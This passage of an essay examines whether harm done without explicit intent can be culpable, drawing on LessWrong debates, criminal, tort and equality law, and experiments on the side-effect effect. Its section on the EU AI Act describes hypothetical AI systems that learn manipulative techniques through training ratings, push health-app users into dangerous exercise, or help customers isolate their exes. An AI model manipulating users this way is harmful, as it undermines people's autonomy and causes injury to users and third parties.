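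Dawkins and Krebs used "manipulation" more broadly than most people do, since they applied it to the male cricket's song even though the female may gain as much as the male. The song still meets the weak requirement that best fits cases such as Mia's whimpering, because it persists as a result of its effect and would do so whether or not it gave the female good reasons. Calling the song manipulative may sound absurd, mostly because the word usually implies some blame and people don't blame crickets.

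In a later chapter, Krebs and Dawkins added that if signals exploit receivers, selection favours receivers who resist, which in turn favours stronger signals. Something similar could happen among Dana's friends without anyone planning it. By the fifth breakup they have heard a lot about terrible boyfriends and discount some of it, so a mild story gets little sympathy, and Dana drifts towards telling stronger ones.

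### The argument over the word "intent"

People in the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can, and on LessWrong, an internet forum that shares members with the movement, came to disagree about how much to make of such patterns. In 2017 Nate Soares, who ran a research institute in Berkeley, wrote a defence of presuming good faith, which *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (Hoffman, 2017) quotes at length. Soares called the ability to expect good intentions a valuable public good, and thought that people use it up when they attack each other's intentions. He accepted that communities sometimes have to deal with people who mean harm, but thought that in small, high-trust groups almost everyone is trying to do what they think is good, even when the results are bad. He also thought it a serious mistake to treat bad results like bad intentions, because losing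 trust in someone's judgement is very different from losing trust in what she is trying to do.

Hoffman replied that this leaves out a large middle ground, in which people follow incentives that reward distortion. A company might test many versions of an advertisement, keep whichever attracts the most customers, and never ask why it works. Hoffman says that the company's strategy is to tell the most convenient lie, even though nobody has decided to mislead anyone. That goes slightly too far, since the truth may sometimes sell best. The strategy is to say whatever sells, true or false, which is close to the indifference that Klenk regards as the mark of manipulation. Hoffman's point about evidence is stronger. When charities he had criticised assured him that they had never held a secret meeting and resolved to lie, he answered that he could judge their public statements without knowing what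 anyone had felt.

In a reply on Hoffman's blog, Alexander Gordon-Brown objected to the term "bad intent", which already has a meaning that we need for the partner who cheats and covers it up, or the salesman who sells you insurance he knows you don't need. Applying such a damning term to milder conduct extends the condemnation without arguing that it is deserved. Another commenter, who had practised criminal law, objected to Hoffman's claim that *mens rea* "is not really a thing". Hoffman then explained that he meant there is no single guilty state that anyone can observe directly, and that public standards have to be standards of conduct. Gervais and Nay (2026) give him some support in *The Phantom Agent*, where they argue that legal intent has never been a simple report on inner states and that courts often infer or impute it, though imputing an intention for practical reasons doesn't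 establish what the defendant wanted.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, one commenter warned that accusations of bad faith are tempting because they require very little evidence. Another suggested replacing the choice between good and bad faith with a distinction between cooperative, defecting and hostile intent. The company with the advertisements treats its customers as tools, which is a good reason to distrust it, but it is not hostile to them. Strategic Dana and vengeful Dana differ in much the same way.

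In 2020 Zack Davis extended Hoffman's position and proposed the term "algorithmic intent" for behaviour that is organised around a result, whether or not the person is conscious of it. One of his examples is a father who sincerely wants a calm talk with his teenage son, but loses his temper whenever calm isn't getting him what he wants. A slip in arithmetic has no such pattern. In a later reply to Soares, Davis said that a claim about algorithmic intent is a prediction about what happens when someone intervenes. The behaviour will resist correction and keep steering events the same way, whereas an honest mistake goes away when you correct it.

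This uses one name for both an unconscious aim and a mere habit, which were hard to tell apart in Joan's case. They need separate terms because the father's family should expect different behaviour from each. If the family agrees to walk out of the room whenever he shouts, a father with an unconscious aim may switch that same evening to sulking or hinting about who pays for the car, while one with a habit may go on shouting for a month even though they leave each time.

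By 2023, Soares had changed his emphasis. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, effective altruists argued about whether its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had cynically used their movement or had recklessly believed in it. (A jury convicted him of fraud later in 2023.) In *Enemies vs Malefactors*, Soares (2023) suspected that the distinction isn't so clear. He thought that most people who exploit a community convince themselves that what they do is fine, and that reading their minds would not reveal malice. He therefore suggested the word "malefactor" for anyone with a pattern of ill effects, whatever their intent. He advised communities to defend themselves against malefactors and treat arguments about malice as recreation, but admitted that he didn't know how to mount such a defence without hurting innocent people.

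This conflicts less with his 2017 view than it first seems. He still thinks that explicit malice is rare, but he no longer thinks its absence should make much difference to how a group protects itself.

One of the replies describes a college cyclist who accepted a drink from a rival and then threw the bottle, still half full, into a ditch. His team nearly expelled him. The person deciding whether to do so was so baffled that he talked to the cyclist first, and found that he hadn't grasped how badly he was breaking the sport's norms. The cyclist was sorry and behaved much better afterwards, and the team learned that it had been doing a poor job of teaching newcomers. If the team had looked only at the pattern of behaviour, it would have missed both his improvement and the lesson about its teaching.

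A pattern of people losing their friends is also not enough to show that someone has done wrong. Suppose Nina, who showed her friends that Tom had been stealing from the holiday fund, exposes two more thieves over the next ten years. Three people have now lost their friends because of her. Counting those people would make her as much of a wrongdoer as Dana, so someone has to check whether the facts justified each loss. Soares's advice works best as a rule about when to step in. If a fifth boyfriend is about to lose all his friends, they shouldn't wait until they have settled what Dana's motives are before ringing him.

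### Failing to notice, and being told

Habitual Dana's main excuse is that she never noticed the pattern, but this excuse is weaker if she had a motive for not noticing. If she saw the pattern, she would have to tell a fairer story and get less sympathy, or keep telling the old one and feel guilty. Her failure to notice might persist for the same reason the story does, because it lets her keep enjoying the sympathy.

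People avoid knowledge that would make selfishness uncomfortable. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, players chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they could see that taking $6 would leave a stranger with $1 instead of $5, about three quarters took the $5. Other players saw only their own payoffs, but could click to reveal the stranger's for free. Nearly half didn't click, and selfish choices were much more common than when both payoffs were visible. But the players who didn't click knew there was something to find out, which makes them more blameworthy than someone whose attention simply drifts.

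Dana's friends can look at how selective her inattention is to see which of these she resembles. If she also forgets birthdays and can't say who came to the last party, she is probably just unobservant. It is more suspicious if she remembers every detail of other people's breakups, changes the subject when anyone mentions a former boyfriend, and notices at once when one gets back in touch with the group.

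A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Hoffman's post argued that if we excuse everyone who sincerely sees no harm in what they do, we reward people for blinding themselves. If Skinner is right, a reward can influence something a person doesn't know she is doing. Friends who hug Dana each time she says "I had no idea" may be teaching her not to notice the harm she does. This is a good reason for them to respond differently, but it isn't evidence that she is at fault.

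So they should tell her, as several people recommended in reply to Soares. One of them reasoned that someone who hurts others by accident will stop after learning of it, while a malicious person will keep going. As he added, real life is messier. A well-meaning person may try to change and fail, as many smokers do, and Dana may deny everything because the charge is false. One accuser may have misread her, or may himself have wanted her out of the way. When four former boyfriends who hardly know each other describe the same behaviour, it is much harder for her to dismiss.

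Even then, Dana doesn't have to agree. The same commenter suggested that a responsible person can think she is probably right, admit she may be wrong, and accept some safeguards. Dana could ask a friend who likes both of them to ring Rob before anyone decides about the summer trip. She would lose very little by doing so, and refusing would be hard to explain if she only wants comfort.

Dana's most revealing response to the warning would be to change her method. Suppose she stops telling the story but starts going silent and leaving the room whenever someone says Rob's name, and the friends still drop him. If she arrived at this through months of trial and error, it could be the old habit in a new form. If it appeared in full the week after the warning, she has probably been aiming at his exclusion, perhaps without admitting it to herself.

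### Misogyny defined by what it does

Kate Manne applies the same kind of thinking to a whole society. In *Down Girl* (2017), she defines misogyny by what it does, as the hostility women face when they step outside the roles a male-dominated society assigns them, and she says its function is to police and enforce those roles. She rejects the common view that misogyny is individual men's hatred of women. The people who deliver the hostility may feel no hatred, and may sincerely think that a particular woman is cold, pushy or a liar.

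Gordon-Brown again objects that we need a word for men who really do hate women. Manne can partly answer this, because she reserves "misogynist" for people whose attitudes or actions are markedly and consistently worse than most people's. A person can therefore contribute to misogyny without being a misogynist, much as someone can act manipulatively without being a manipulative person.

Elster's objection is harder to answer. Hostility may regularly push women back into their roles without persisting for that reason. In a household, it is easy to see how the effect could sustain the behaviour. A husband sulks when his wife works late, she starts coming home earlier, and he learns to sulk. But a man who posts insults about a politician he will never meet gains nothing if she resigns, and may not even hear about it. He may keep posting because other men online approve, in which case her resignation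 is a regular effect of the insults and not their function in Wright's sense. Manne could fairly say that this makes no difference to the politician, but it matters to anyone who wants the insults to stop, because a man who posts for approval will find someone else to insult when she resigns, and will probably lose interest if the approval stops.

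## What the law requires: purpose, knowledge or effect alone

Friends who can't tell whether Dana has an aim or a habit can wait to see what she does after her next breakup, but a court has to reach a verdict on what has already happened. Legislators and judges must therefore decide in advance how much a court has to establish about a person's state of mind. They have set very different requirements, depending on what was at stake.

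Most of the rules below would never apply to someone like Dana. To compare them, we can suppose that each one covered Rob's loss of his friends, and that the friends' own choice to drop him did not break the chain of causation.

### Four defined terms

American criminal statutes used to describe guilty minds with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters of the *Model Penal Code* wanted legislatures to replace them with four defined terms, which are, from most to least culpable, "purposely", "knowingly", "recklessly" and "negligently". *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022) calls these provisions the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law. New Jersey, for example, copied the definition of "purposely" almost word for word into its *General requirements of culpability*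 (2022).

A legislature that follows the Code can choose which state of mind each offence requires. If it doesn't specify one, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness. The Dana who acts from habit is negligent at most, so she would be guilty only if the legislature had expressly decided to punish negligence. A worse state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so proof that someone acted on purpose is enough for an offence that requires recklessness.

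The distinction between purpose and knowledge matters less often than one might expect. In *What Does Intent Mean?*, Crump imagines a killer who admits he knew his victim would die but says he didn't care either way. Under the Code he did not kill purposely, because the death was not his conscious object, but he is still a murderer because knowing killings also count as murder. The distinction does matter for helping someone commit suicide, which is a crime under the Code only if the helper acts purposely. The official commentary explains that the offence does not cover casual conduct that the person did not seriously intend as help or persuasion.

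A purpose requirement makes sense for conduct that is usually innocent, such as talking to friends about a breakup. A legislature would be unwise to make it a crime to cost someone his friends, but if it did, it would do best to require purpose. A court could then convict vengeful Dana and strategic Dana but not knowing Dana, and people could still confide in their friends without worrying about the law.

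American tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another, treats knowing Dana more harshly. Crump sets out the definition of intention from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law. A person intends a consequence if she acts in order to produce it or knows that it is "substantially certain" to result. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a company runs an aluminium smelter knowing that particles from it will damage the neighbours' land. The company causes this damage intentionally, even though it regrets it.

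Taken literally, this rule would make many useful businesses intentional wrongdoers. A railway company can be sure that its trains will injure some people over the years, and a knife manufacturer can be sure that some of its customers will cut themselves. The official commentary therefore limits the rule to harm that the person knows will befall a particular victim or a small class of potential victims. Crump finds it ironic that a boss who knowingly sends three workers into toxic air intends their injuries, while one who sends thousands may not. He is right that the second boss is no less to blame. The limit is meant to keep ordinary industry out of this part of the law, and it has little to do with anyone's state of mind. It wouldn't exempt the Dana who knows, because she knows exactly who will be harmed.

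### From Hyam to Woollin

English prosecutors must prove that a murder defendant intended to kill or to cause really serious harm. Judges spent nearly forty years working out what intention means when a defendant foresaw the harm but did not want it.

In the *Smith* case, reported in 1961, a man had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car. The House of Lords applied a severe rule, treating him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed this in 1967, and since then juries have had to decide what the defendant himself had in mind. If the jury believes he never noticed the danger, he is not guilty of murder.

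In 1974 the House of Lords decided the case of Mrs Hyam, who feared that her former lover, Mr Jones, was about to marry a Mrs Booth. After making sure that Mr Jones was not there, Mrs Hyam set fire to Mrs Booth's house at night with petrol. Two of Mrs Booth's children died. Mrs Hyam said she had only wanted to frighten their mother. The trial judge had told the jury that this made no difference if she knew that death or serious harm was highly probable, and the Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two. The three judges in the majority each described the necessary degree of risk differently.

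*R v Moloney* (1985) narrowed the test. After a family party, a drunk young soldier and the stepfather he loved competed to see who could load a shotgun faster. The soldier won, his stepfather dared him to pull the trigger, and he did. He said it had never crossed his mind that he might hurt anyone. The Lords replaced his murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Bridge explained that foreseeing a probable death is not the same as intending it, and is only evidence from which a jury may infer intention. He worried that if taking a serious risk were enough, a driver who overtook on a narrow lane and killed an oncoming cyclist could be guilty of murder. He also thought that nobody could define degrees of probability precisely enough to base a rule on them.

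He did not make clear what happens when the defendant is certain of the result. Lord Hailsham had given the standard example in *Hyam*, which Duff discusses in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. The passengers' deaths are neither his end nor his means, but they are inseparable from the explosion he intends. Lord Hailsham thought it obvious that the man intends those deaths too.

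Lord Bridge suggested asking juries whether the harm was a "natural consequence" of the act, and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. Within a year, a jury that had heard these two questions convicted two striking miners of murder. The miners had pushed a concrete block off a bridge in front of a taxi taking another miner to work, and the block killed the driver. They said they had only meant to block the road and frighten the passenger. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the Lords agreed that the questions were misleading because they left out probability.

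The Lords finally settled on a test in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to seriously harm the baby. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious harm. The Lords decided that this was a mistake and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Under their test, where the defendant may not have wanted the harm, a jury may find that he intended it only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, "barring some unforeseen intervention", and he realised this.

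Lord Steyn gave practical reasons for setting the threshold as high as virtual certainty. Juries can understand the test, and it separates intention from recklessness, and so murder from manslaughter. He accepted that a terrorist who gives a warning and then kills a bomb-disposal expert might escape a murder conviction, because that death was not virtually certain, but a judge can also impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

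Under this test, a jury could find that Knowing Dana intended the friends to drop Rob, because she is virtually certain that they will. If she had thought it only likely, she would be reckless at most.

Whether a jury *must* find intention in such a case is less clear. The official direction only covers when jurors are entitled to find it, but Lord Steyn also wrote that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. The question arose again in an appeal summarised by LCCSA, an association of London defence solicitors. A group of youths had robbed a young man and thrown him off a bridge into a wide river, although one of them said the man had told them he couldn't swim. In 2003 the Court of Appeal held that the test was still a rule about evidence, but added that there was very little to choose between the two readings. A defendant who knew that throwing someone off a bridge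 was certain to kill them will rarely persuade a jury that he didn't intend the death.

Judges do not always treat knowledge this way. Duff describes Mr Lynch, who drove members of the IRA to and from the place where they killed a policeman, because he thought they would shoot him if he refused. The Lords considered that he had intended to assist the murder, however unwillingly. In *Gillick*, they thought a doctor who prescribes contraceptives to a girl of fifteen could deny intending to assist unlawful sex, even if she knows she is making it easier. Neither Lynch nor the doctor wanted the crime to happen, and both knew they were helping. The Lords probably treated them differently because they thought the doctor was doing her job properly. If so, their view of her intention depended partly on their judgment that she had done nothing wrong, and we can't use it as independent evidence for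 that judgment.

### "Because of" or "in spite of"

The aircraft bomber has no defence in the fact that he only wanted the insurance money, but a legislature that foresees a harm without aiming at it can have such a defence. Massachusetts used to rank every military veteran who passed a civil service examination above every applicant who was not a veteran. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In 1973 Helen Feeney got the third-highest score on one of these examinations but was listed behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower.

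The legislators must have known that the law would harm women. One of the judges who first heard Feeney's case wrote that the harm was inevitable and asked how anyone could call it unintended. But in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld the law. The majority held that someone who challenges a neutral law under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection must prove a discriminatory purpose, meaning that the legislature chose the law at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its harmful effects on a group.

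The Court's reasons were mostly about the proper role of judges. Almost every law affects some groups more than others, and the majority thought elected legislators should weigh those effects, since voters can correct legislators' mistakes. The majority also found little sign of a hidden purpose, because the law also disadvantaged the many men who were not veterans, and the state had repeatedly taken care to include women who had served.

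*Intent & Equal Protection* (1983) argued that the decision had made the intent test virtually useless for detecting race and sex discrimination. The worry seems fair, since a legislature can nearly always point to some respectable goal. The Court left one way around the problem by treating a law's effects as evidence that it was never really neutral if no neutral explanation of them is plausible. Dana's friends could reason the same way if she kept telling her story to people who could not comfort her but could withdraw invitations.

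By this standard, vengeful Dana and strategic Dana have the required purpose and knowing Dana does not. The Court's phrase "because of" may also cover the Dana who would have kept quiet if Rob were going to stay. Frances Kamm would say that this Dana acts because of his exclusion without intending it, as the party host acts because her guests will help clean up. The Court had no reason to consider that possibility.

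### Harassment at work

Under section 26 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, harassment is unwanted conduct related to a protected characteristic, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, that has "the purpose or effect" of violating another person's dignity or creating a hostile, degrading or humiliating environment for them.

Dana's story about Rob would not normally count, because it doesn't relate to any of these characteristics. But suppose they work in the same office, her story dwells on his religion, and their colleagues start to make his days miserable. If she told it in order to humiliate him, she has harassed him even if nobody joins in. If she didn't, an employment tribunal has to consider how Rob sees it, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for her conduct to have the effect of humiliating him, but the law doesn't list foresight among these factors.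 Even unlucky Dana could therefore be liable, unless the tribunal decides that only the colleagues are responsible for what they did.

The victim need not be the person the conduct is about. In an example from the *Equality Act 2010 Explanatory Notes*, a white worker who sees a black colleague being racially abused may have a claim if the abuse creates an offensive environment for her.

The notes don't explain why Parliament included effects. It may have done so because someone who dreads going to work has the same problem whether or not her colleagues meant any harm, and because anyone accused of harassment can say he was only joking. The usual remedy is compensation rather than prison, which makes it less unfair to hold people liable for effects they didn't intend. The requirement that the effect be reasonable partly protects people who say ordinary things to unusually sensitive colleagues.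 According to the notes, tribunals must also weigh freedom of expression.

### What a partner ought to know

In England and Wales, a defendant can be convicted of controlling or coercive behaviour without proof that he knew its effect on the victim. Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* applies to someone who repeatedly or continuously controls or coerces a partner, former partner or relative, if this has a serious effect on that person and he "knows or ought to know" that it will. He ought to know whatever a reasonable person with the same information would know. The effect is serious if the victim has feared violence at least twice, or has suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts everyday life. The maximum sentence is five years.

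Imprisoning people for what they failed to notice is unusual, and the standard here is lower than the *Model Penal Code*'s, which requires even negligence to be a gross departure from reasonable care. The other conditions partly make up for this by excluding single incidents, however cruel, and patterns of behaviour that merely annoy.

According to *Controlling Coercive Behaviour* (2021), the offence was a direct response to the government's new 2013 definition of domestic violence, which covered patterns of incidents as well as single ones. The statute does not explain why Parliament chose "ought to know". But a man who reads his girlfriend's messages and decides whom she may see often thinks of himself as protective. If the prosecution had to prove that he knew how much distress he was causing, he would benefit from having paid no attention to how she felt. The statute gives him a defence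 if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable, but not if he made her fear violence.

The section originally covered former partners only if they still lived together. The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 removed that condition, so the section now covers defendants like Dana. Her conversations with friends might still not amount to controlling or coercive behaviour *towards Rob*. The case would be much stronger if the two were still a couple and she told his friends every week that he was sick of them, until they stopped calling and he was too distressed to go to work. Vengeful, strategic and knowing Dana would then face a strong case. Unlucky Dana would not, since a reasonable person with her information would have expected the friends to keep calling.

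A reasonable person with "the same information" as habitual Dana would have seen four earlier breakups and would know what happens next. However, a law about abusive relationships is badly suited to someone who does a moderate amount of harm in every relationship, because the offence concerns repeated behaviour towards one person and Dana's is spread over five. Her earlier boyfriends could help to prove what she ought to have known about Rob, but if she treated each of them badly for only a week, she may have committed no offence against any of them.

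### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits certain AI systems that manipulate people. The European Commission's first draft in 2021 covered only subliminal techniques used in order to distort someone's behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the final version is broader, covering subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting what people do.

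The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 expressly includes harm to "another person", so the person who suffers, like Rob, need not be the person the system influenced.

In February 2025 the European Commission published its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes as non-binding. Under the Commission's guidelines, a technique is "purposefully manipulative" if someone designed it to undermine people's free choice, or if it "objectively" aims to do so, even if no human intended this. For example, a system might learn to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulation earned it better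 ratings during training. Incidental manipulation does not count, as long as the company took proper precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely.

In the terms used for habits, a technique a system has learned because it works has a function, but an incidental effect does not. The Commission has in effect stretched "purposefully" to cover techniques that have a function. This suits the aim of the ban, but a court could still give the word its usual meaning.

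One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot meant to help people live healthily. It exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, which could give one of them a heart attack. The company never wanted this, but it has still broken the law if it took no appropriate steps to prevent it. "Effect alone" therefore doesn't quite describe the rule, because a careful company has a better defence than a careless one.

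Dana herself would not breach Article 5, even if a chatbot helped her write her messages, because the Act's obligations for people who use AI systems do not apply to purely personal use. But a company would be in habitual Dana's position if its messaging assistant had learned which version of a breakup gets the most sympathy and regularly helped customers take friends away from their exes. The company could not defend itself by saying that nobody there had noticed. Showing that every sentence was true might not help either, since the Commission suggests taking guidance from EU consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead people if a trader presents it in a distorting way. The company's best argument would be that losing some friends is not a significant enough harm.

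The Commission says that the ban protects people's autonomy and dignity, and stops AI systems from reducing people to tools for someone else's ends. It also compares the Act to product safety law, which is meant to prevent injuries, not just punish them. A rule that required proof of intention would do little good against a dangerous product if nobody had intended harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission gives their severity as one reason to interpret the prohibitions narrowly.

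### What Rob's friends could learn from a verdict

The table shows how these rules would treat each Dana if every rule covered Rob's loss of his friends and its other conditions were met. For the AI Act, a company takes Dana's place.

| Rule | Vengeful or strategic | Knowing | Habitual | Unlucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Penal Code*, offence requiring purpose | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Model Penal Code*, offence that names no mental state | Yes | Yes | No | No |
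| *Restatement* definition of intent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Woollin* | Yes | The jury may find intention | No | No |
| *Feeney* | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coercive behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a reasonable person would have seen the pattern | No |
| Harassment | Yes | Yes, if the effect was reasonable | Yes, if the effect was reasonable | Yes, if the effect was reasonable |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if the company took precautions |

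None of the rules distinguishes vengeful Dana, who hated Rob, from strategic Dana, who merely found him inconvenient. For most legal purposes, a person intends the means as much as the end. Lord Bridge thought that judges often need to explain to juries that intention is different from motive. A judge may still consider motive when choosing a sentence.

In *Hyam*, Lord Diplock argued that the law should not distinguish between wanting a harm and knowing that it is likely, because in both cases the person is willing to produce it. This is persuasive about a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money. He is prepared to kill everyone on board, so it hardly matters that he would have been just as happy with an empty plane. The argument is much less persuasive about smaller harms that people accept as part of ordinary life. There is nothing wrong with applying for a job knowing that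 if you succeed, someone else will be disappointed, but it would be spiteful to apply in order to disappoint them.

When lawmakers require less proof about a person's state of mind, they usually require more of something else, such as repetition or serious harm, or set a milder penalty. So the rules that cover habitual Dana do not show that Parliament or the EU thought her as bad as vengeful Dana. A tribunal can order someone to pay compensation for harassment without deciding that she is a bad person, just as the careful builder can owe the college money for finishing its dormitory late.

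The friends could learn even less from an acquittal. A jury that thinks a defendant probably wanted his victim dead must still acquit him of murder if it has a reasonable doubt, because convicting him would risk sending an innocent man to prison for life. Dana's friends are not sending anyone to prison, so they may reasonably think worse of her on weaker evidence. They should still ask for her side before they drop her, though they did not ask for Rob's.

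## Experiments on how people judge side effects and indirect harm

Before Rob's friends think worse of Dana, they have to decide whether she meant to hurt him, without a judge to explain what "meant to" covers. Psychologists study this kind of decision with short stories that state what a character wants and expects to happen, so readers, unlike Rob's friends, don't have to guess what anyone is thinking. Many readers still call a harm intentional even when the character has no wish to cause it.

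### The chairman who doesn't care

The best-known story comes from *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003). Knobe showed it to 78 people in a Manhattan park. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Half of the participants, chosen at random, instead read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

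Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. A second experiment with 42 people had a similar result. In one version, a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends his soldiers into the line of fire, and in the other he sends them out of it. Of the people who read the first version, 77% said he put the soldiers in danger intentionally, but only 30% of those who read the second said he took them out of danger intentionally.

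Psychologists call this difference the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. It surprised philosophers because the chairman states the same attitude in both versions, which differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad. In both, he resembles knowing Dana, who is almost certain that the friends will drop Rob but talks to them for another reason. If people judged her as they judge the chairman in the harmful version, most would say that she intentionally made Rob lose his friends.

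Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional. He suggested that the difference between blame and praise might explain the difference in judgements of intention. But the correlation can't show which judgement came first, and people may have blamed the chairman because they already thought he had acted intentionally.

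### What people expect others to care about

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people react to a bad outcome by blaming someone, and then justify the blame by exaggerating how much that person intended the outcome.

Knobe later proposed that moral expectations are part of the concept of intentional action and don't distort it from outside. On a scale of attitudes from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), we expect a decent chairman to be at least slightly against harming the environment, say at −1, and slightly in favour of helping it, say at +1. A chairman who doesn't care is at 0 on both. He is more willing to harm the environment than we expect, so we call the harm intentional, but he is less keen to help it than we expect, so we don't call the help intentional.

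Richard Holton thinks the answers are rational. On his account, someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but someone who complies with a norm does so intentionally only if the norm guides what she does. A driver who knows she is doing 50 in a 30 zone is speeding intentionally, even if she only wants to get home. If a slow tractor is keeping her under the limit, she isn't obeying it intentionally. Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo also think the answers are rational, but because breaking a norm reveals more about a person than following it, since almost anyone might do the normal thing. They expect this to hold for any norm, even one that is only a statistical regularity.

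Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019), in *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, tested these explanations against each other with a story about Snoj, who lives on the planet Zeik and wants his tree to grow as high as possible. A shopkeeper warns him that a fertiliser will also affect the flowers next to the tree, but Snoj doesn't care and uses it anyway. In the first study, 320 people on a German university campus each read one version of the story and rated how far they agreed that Snoj brought about the side effect intentionally, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally), with 4 meaning "unsure".

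| What the side effect breaks or fits | Breaks it | Fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Morality: a neighbour's beloved flowers die, or more of them grow | 4.88 | 3.45 |
| A rule that gardens may contain only yellow flowers | 4.23 | 3.23 |
| A custom: everyone else grows only yellow flowers | 4.60 | 3.50 |
| A regularity: all flowers on the planet happen to be yellow | 3.15 | 3.45 |

People found it more intentional to grow blue flowers where everyone else grows yellow ones than to grow yellow ones. Growing blue flowers isn't immoral, so the effect isn't limited to morality. The difference disappeared when yellow was only the usual colour of the planet's flowers. This counts against Uttich and Lombrozo's account, because a blue flower would be just as surprising in that case.

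Proft and colleagues compared rival explanations of this pattern in four further studies. The attitude people expected Snoj to have matched the pattern best, ahead of blame, surprise and whether the norm was prescriptive. In the sixth study they changed the expected attitude, and judgements of intention changed as predicted. These results are good support for Knobe's later theory, although people rated even the death of the neighbour's flowers less than one point above "unsure" for intention.

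Other experiments confirm that the badness of the outcome is not enough to explain the effect. In *Mental state attributions and the side-effect effect* (Sripada, 2011), 450 people read about a chairman whose plan would either help a neighbouring organisation or force it to close. When the neighbour was a chemical company that polluted parks and streams, people on average thought its closure was slightly good. They still agreed that the chairman had harmed it intentionally, and agreed much less that he had helped it intentionally in the other version. Sripada thinks that when a chairman says he doesn't care about harming something, people take this as evidence that he is against that thing, and then check whether the outcome fits his values. Badness may still have some influence, because the gap between harming and helping was 3.01 points on a seven-point scale when the neighbour was a charity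 that cleaned up the parks, and 1.97 when it was the polluter.

Shepard and Wolff's *Intentionality, Evaluative Judgments, and Causal Structure* used stories about rules that deserve to be broken. In one of the eight stories, a church bans interracial couples from its events. A deacon invites a married couple to perform because they are the most talented people he knows, and says he doesn't care whether this breaks the rule. The 32 students who took part thought that breaking such rules was good and following them was bad, but they still agreed that characters like the deacon broke the rules intentionally (1.67 on a scale from −4 to +4). They tended to disagree that characters who followed the rules did so intentionally (−0.62). Shepard and Wolff argue that these judgments depend on whether someone has overcome pressure not to act. Holton's theory predicts the same result, because the deacon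 knows he is breaking a rule.

If any of these theories is right, how the friends judge Dana will depend partly on what they think she owes Rob. Someone who believes that former partners should protect each other's friendships will judge the knowing Dana's conduct to be more intentional than someone who thinks people may say what they like after a breakup will. The two could agree on every fact about her state of mind and still disagree about whether she "did it intentionally".

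### "Knowingly" or "intentionally"

Perhaps people say the chairman acted intentionally only because a yes-or-no question gives them no better way to criticise him, and a "no" may sound like an excuse. Guglielmo and Malle (2010) reported six studies of this controversy in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* In the last two, participants could choose between several descriptions of what a character had done, and they rarely chose the one that said he had brought about a bad side effect intentionally. Participants distinguished doing it "knowingly" from doing it "intentionally", even when the conduct was immoral.

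Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2020), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, found in four experiments that people interpret the question about harm differently from the question about help. When asked whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, they take the question to mean "Did he act intentionally, knowing that this would cause harm?" He did, so they say yes. When asked whether he helped it intentionally, they take the question to be whether helping was what he was doing or his reason for acting. Since he acted for profit, they say no. On these readings both answers are correct, and the 82% who said he harmed the environment intentionally were not claiming that he aimed at the harm.

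Lau and Reisenzein (2016), in *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect*, asked German speakers two questions about each story: whether the character had brought about the bad side effect intentionally, and whether it had been his intention to bring it about. One story was a translation of Knobe's. In another, a minister of education improves the universities knowing that many applicants will lose their chance of a place. In a third, a sniper knows that the flash of his rifle will reveal his position. The table shows how many people answered yes to each question.

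| Story | Did he do it intentionally? | Was it his intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Minister (320 students) | 30% | 10% |
| Sniper (the same students) | 33% | 4% |
| Chairman (123 students) | 76% | 32% |
| Nine stories, harm a side effect (45 students) | 32% | 18% |
| The same nine stories, harm a means or a separate goal | 81% | 76% |

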